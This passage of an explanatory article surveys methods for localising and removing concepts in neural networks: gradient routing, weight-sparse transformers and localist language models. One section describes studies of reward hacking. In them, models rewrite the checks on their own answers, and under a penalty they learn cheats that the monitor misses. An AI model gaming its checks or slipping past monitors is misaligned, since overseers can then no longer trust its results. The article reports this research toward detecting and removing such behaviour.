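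Another approach makes the model pass its information through a layer of named concepts. In the concept bottleneck models that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, an image classifier first scores concepts such as wing colour and then identifies the bird from those scores alone. Developers have to name every concept and label the training images for each one. A score can still carry information beyond the concept it is named after. If the network gives "red wings" a score of 0.81 for one species and 0.83 for another, the later layer can use the difference to tell them apart.

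### Keeping a bad habit in a removable part

Gradient routing can also apply to behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward, which sometimes include cheating. Developers can penalise cheating that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced this problem in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model had to reach a target number by combining a given list of numbers. It returned its answer and the code that checked it, so it could cheat by changing the check. The monitor detected only checks that always passed. When the researchers penalised those, the model instead deleted the rule against using a number twice in about 26% of its attempts.

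The researchers then left the reward unchanged and used the monitor to route learning. When it flagged an attempt, only a removable set of added neurons learned from it. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted those neurons. In a version where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. A model trained with the same added neurons but no routing still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the deletion.

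This doesn't show that the deleted neurons held every way of cheating. An easy cheat earned the full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to find cheats the monitor would miss. Smaller experiments are more informative. In one, a model with 135 million parameters got extra reward for answers such as "A banana is indeed yellow", and the monitor caught "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". A penalty taught the model to write "indeed" every time. Across six tasks of this kind, routing suppressed both the cheats the monitor caught and those it missed, including in tasks where the model used the missed ones throughout training.

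The largest test used a model with 32 billion parameters and a fixed set of programming examples, half of which showed cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating examples were labelled. After the deletion, the model cheated on none of 99 new tasks even when prompted to cheat, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, models trained with most of the methods rarely cheated, and the difference was unclear. The researchers trained only one model per method.

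### Forcing most weights to zero

The method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require anyone to name a concept in advance. The researchers, all at OpenAI, limited how many connections the network could have. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated concepts. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a full network and gradually tightened the limit, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

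They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall error.

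The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Understanding a circuit can also reveal how to attack it. One model determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

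A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one of similar ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights is fixed, forcing more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A larger network improves both, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect this kind of model ever to match the most capable ones. To get around this, they trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and made the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark changed too. They describe these results as preliminary.

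Even with so few connections, models doing more complex tasks spread concepts over several parts that also do other work. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. But a weight with a clear explanation may be only one piece of a concept.

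### "Localist" language models

In *Localist LLMs*, Diederich (2025) proposes language models with a "locality dial" that developers could turn between localised and distributed representations. The method divides the input into blocks and penalises attention weights that connect different blocks. The paper proves that with strong enough penalties, almost all attention stays in the right block. At most about e^(−δ/τ) of the attention escapes, where δ is the margin by which the right block outscores the others and τ controls how sharply attention concentrates. With the suggested settings of δ = 2 and τ = 0.1, this limit is about two parts in a billion.

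The proof assumes the margin, but achieving it is most of what developers would need to do. A second theoretical paper, *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (Diederich, 2025), proposes adding new blocks automatically where attention is too spread out, so that developers don't have to define them all beforehand. It defines blocks as sets of token positions and penalises the columns of the attention weights that belong to each block. But a standard transformer applies the same attention weights at every position, so no columns belong to particular positions.

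The experiments use a simpler penalty, which adds up the attention between blocks and gives more weight to blocks that are further apart. In *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, Diederich (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on one book. An early version used fixed blocks of five tokens and raised perplexity about 6.6-fold, to roughly 50. The later version placed block boundaries where neighbouring tokens differed in meaning and applied the penalty mainly in the last layers. Its perplexity was 7.87 ± 0.65 over five runs, compared with 7.57 ± 0.67 for the ordinary model.

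Those ranges overlap almost completely, but both models used the same five random seeds, so runs with the same seed should be compared. The differences averaged 0.30, and the reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of only about 0.07. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.39 for the average difference. Five runs are enough to show a small, consistent drop in performance on this book. Because only the random seed changed, they provide no evidence about other text, larger models or training from scratch.

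The bigger problem is that the successful version is hardly localised. Its attention was as spread out as the ordinary model's, with an entropy of 2.43 bits compared with 2.42. The share of attention that followed the blocks was 0.194, compared with 0.119 without the penalty. A version with the full penalty in every layer reached 0.509, but its perplexity was 22% higher than the ordinary model's. Diederich describes the blocks in the successful version as guidance rather than rigid constraints, but an equally fair explanation is that the model lost little performance because most of its attention did not follow them.

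Concentrated attention also would not localise a concept in the sense that matters for removing it. Attention determines which token positions a model takes information from. The information at each position can still be spread over all 768 entries of GPT-2's residual stream, and the weights that compute it can be anywhere in the model. In the paper's example sentence, 58% of the attention from the final full stop went to "The neural network", which Diederich takes as evidence that the model bases its decision on the subject. But that phrase contains the first token, which often receives a lot of attention in language models regardless of its meaning, so the 58% may partly reflect this effect.

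### Does the labelled part contain the whole concept?

The methods differ in what they confine and in how much somebody has to know beforehand:

| Method | What it localises | Who names the concept | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing (2024) | learning, in chosen neurons or residual-stream entries | developers, by labelling some text | 0.7 billion parameters |
| Selective gradient masking | weights of chosen neurons and attention heads | developers, by labelling some text | 254 million |
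| GRAM | weights of one module per subject | developers, by labelling some text | 5 billion |
| Routing with a monitor | weights of added neurons | developers, by building the monitor | 8 billion (reinforcement learning), 32 billion (fixed examples) |
| Experts with a learned router | weights of whole experts | nobody | 8 billion, with the original weights frozen |
| Weight-sparse transformers | connections, so each task uses few neurons | nobody | tens of millions of nonzero weights |
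| Localist language models | attention between groups of tokens | developers or an automatic rule, by defining blocks | 124 million |

A label can be wrong because part of the concept is elsewhere in the network, or because the labelled part also holds other things. The largest experiment in *Gradient Routing* shows both problems. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers sent the updates for 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so they had clearly contributed a lot to the model's general ability.

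The researchers then repaired the model with a little ordinary text and retrained it on just two biology documents. Its error on biology was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Some knowledge of biology had therefore collected in the deleted neurons and was slow to return. But most of the initial rise in error had disappeared, so that rise was a very poor measure of how much knowledge the deletion had removed.

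The evidence for absorption is also mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in their trained model's removable weights than in its other weights. Ward and colleagues looked for the same separation in small experiments, did not find a strong one, and call their evidence for absorption weak. Roland and colleagues haven't tested it directly. Routing may work for several reasons, and developers who don't know which applies can't be sure it will work on a new concept.

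Useful skills can also end up in the removable part. Ward and colleagues let unflagged attempts update both parts of the model, so the model could learn some of the real task in the neurons they later deleted. They limited this by also training the model with those neurons switched off. For the number puzzle, this extra training used separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat. For the six small tasks, it used the same tasks with a penalty for any cheating that the monitor caught. Without the extra training, performance on the real task fell to almost zero in two of those six.

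Better masks can't separate abilities that depend on much of the same knowledge, such as making a vaccine and making a biological weapon. Even complete deletion removes only what the model learned in training, so an attacker can put the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.
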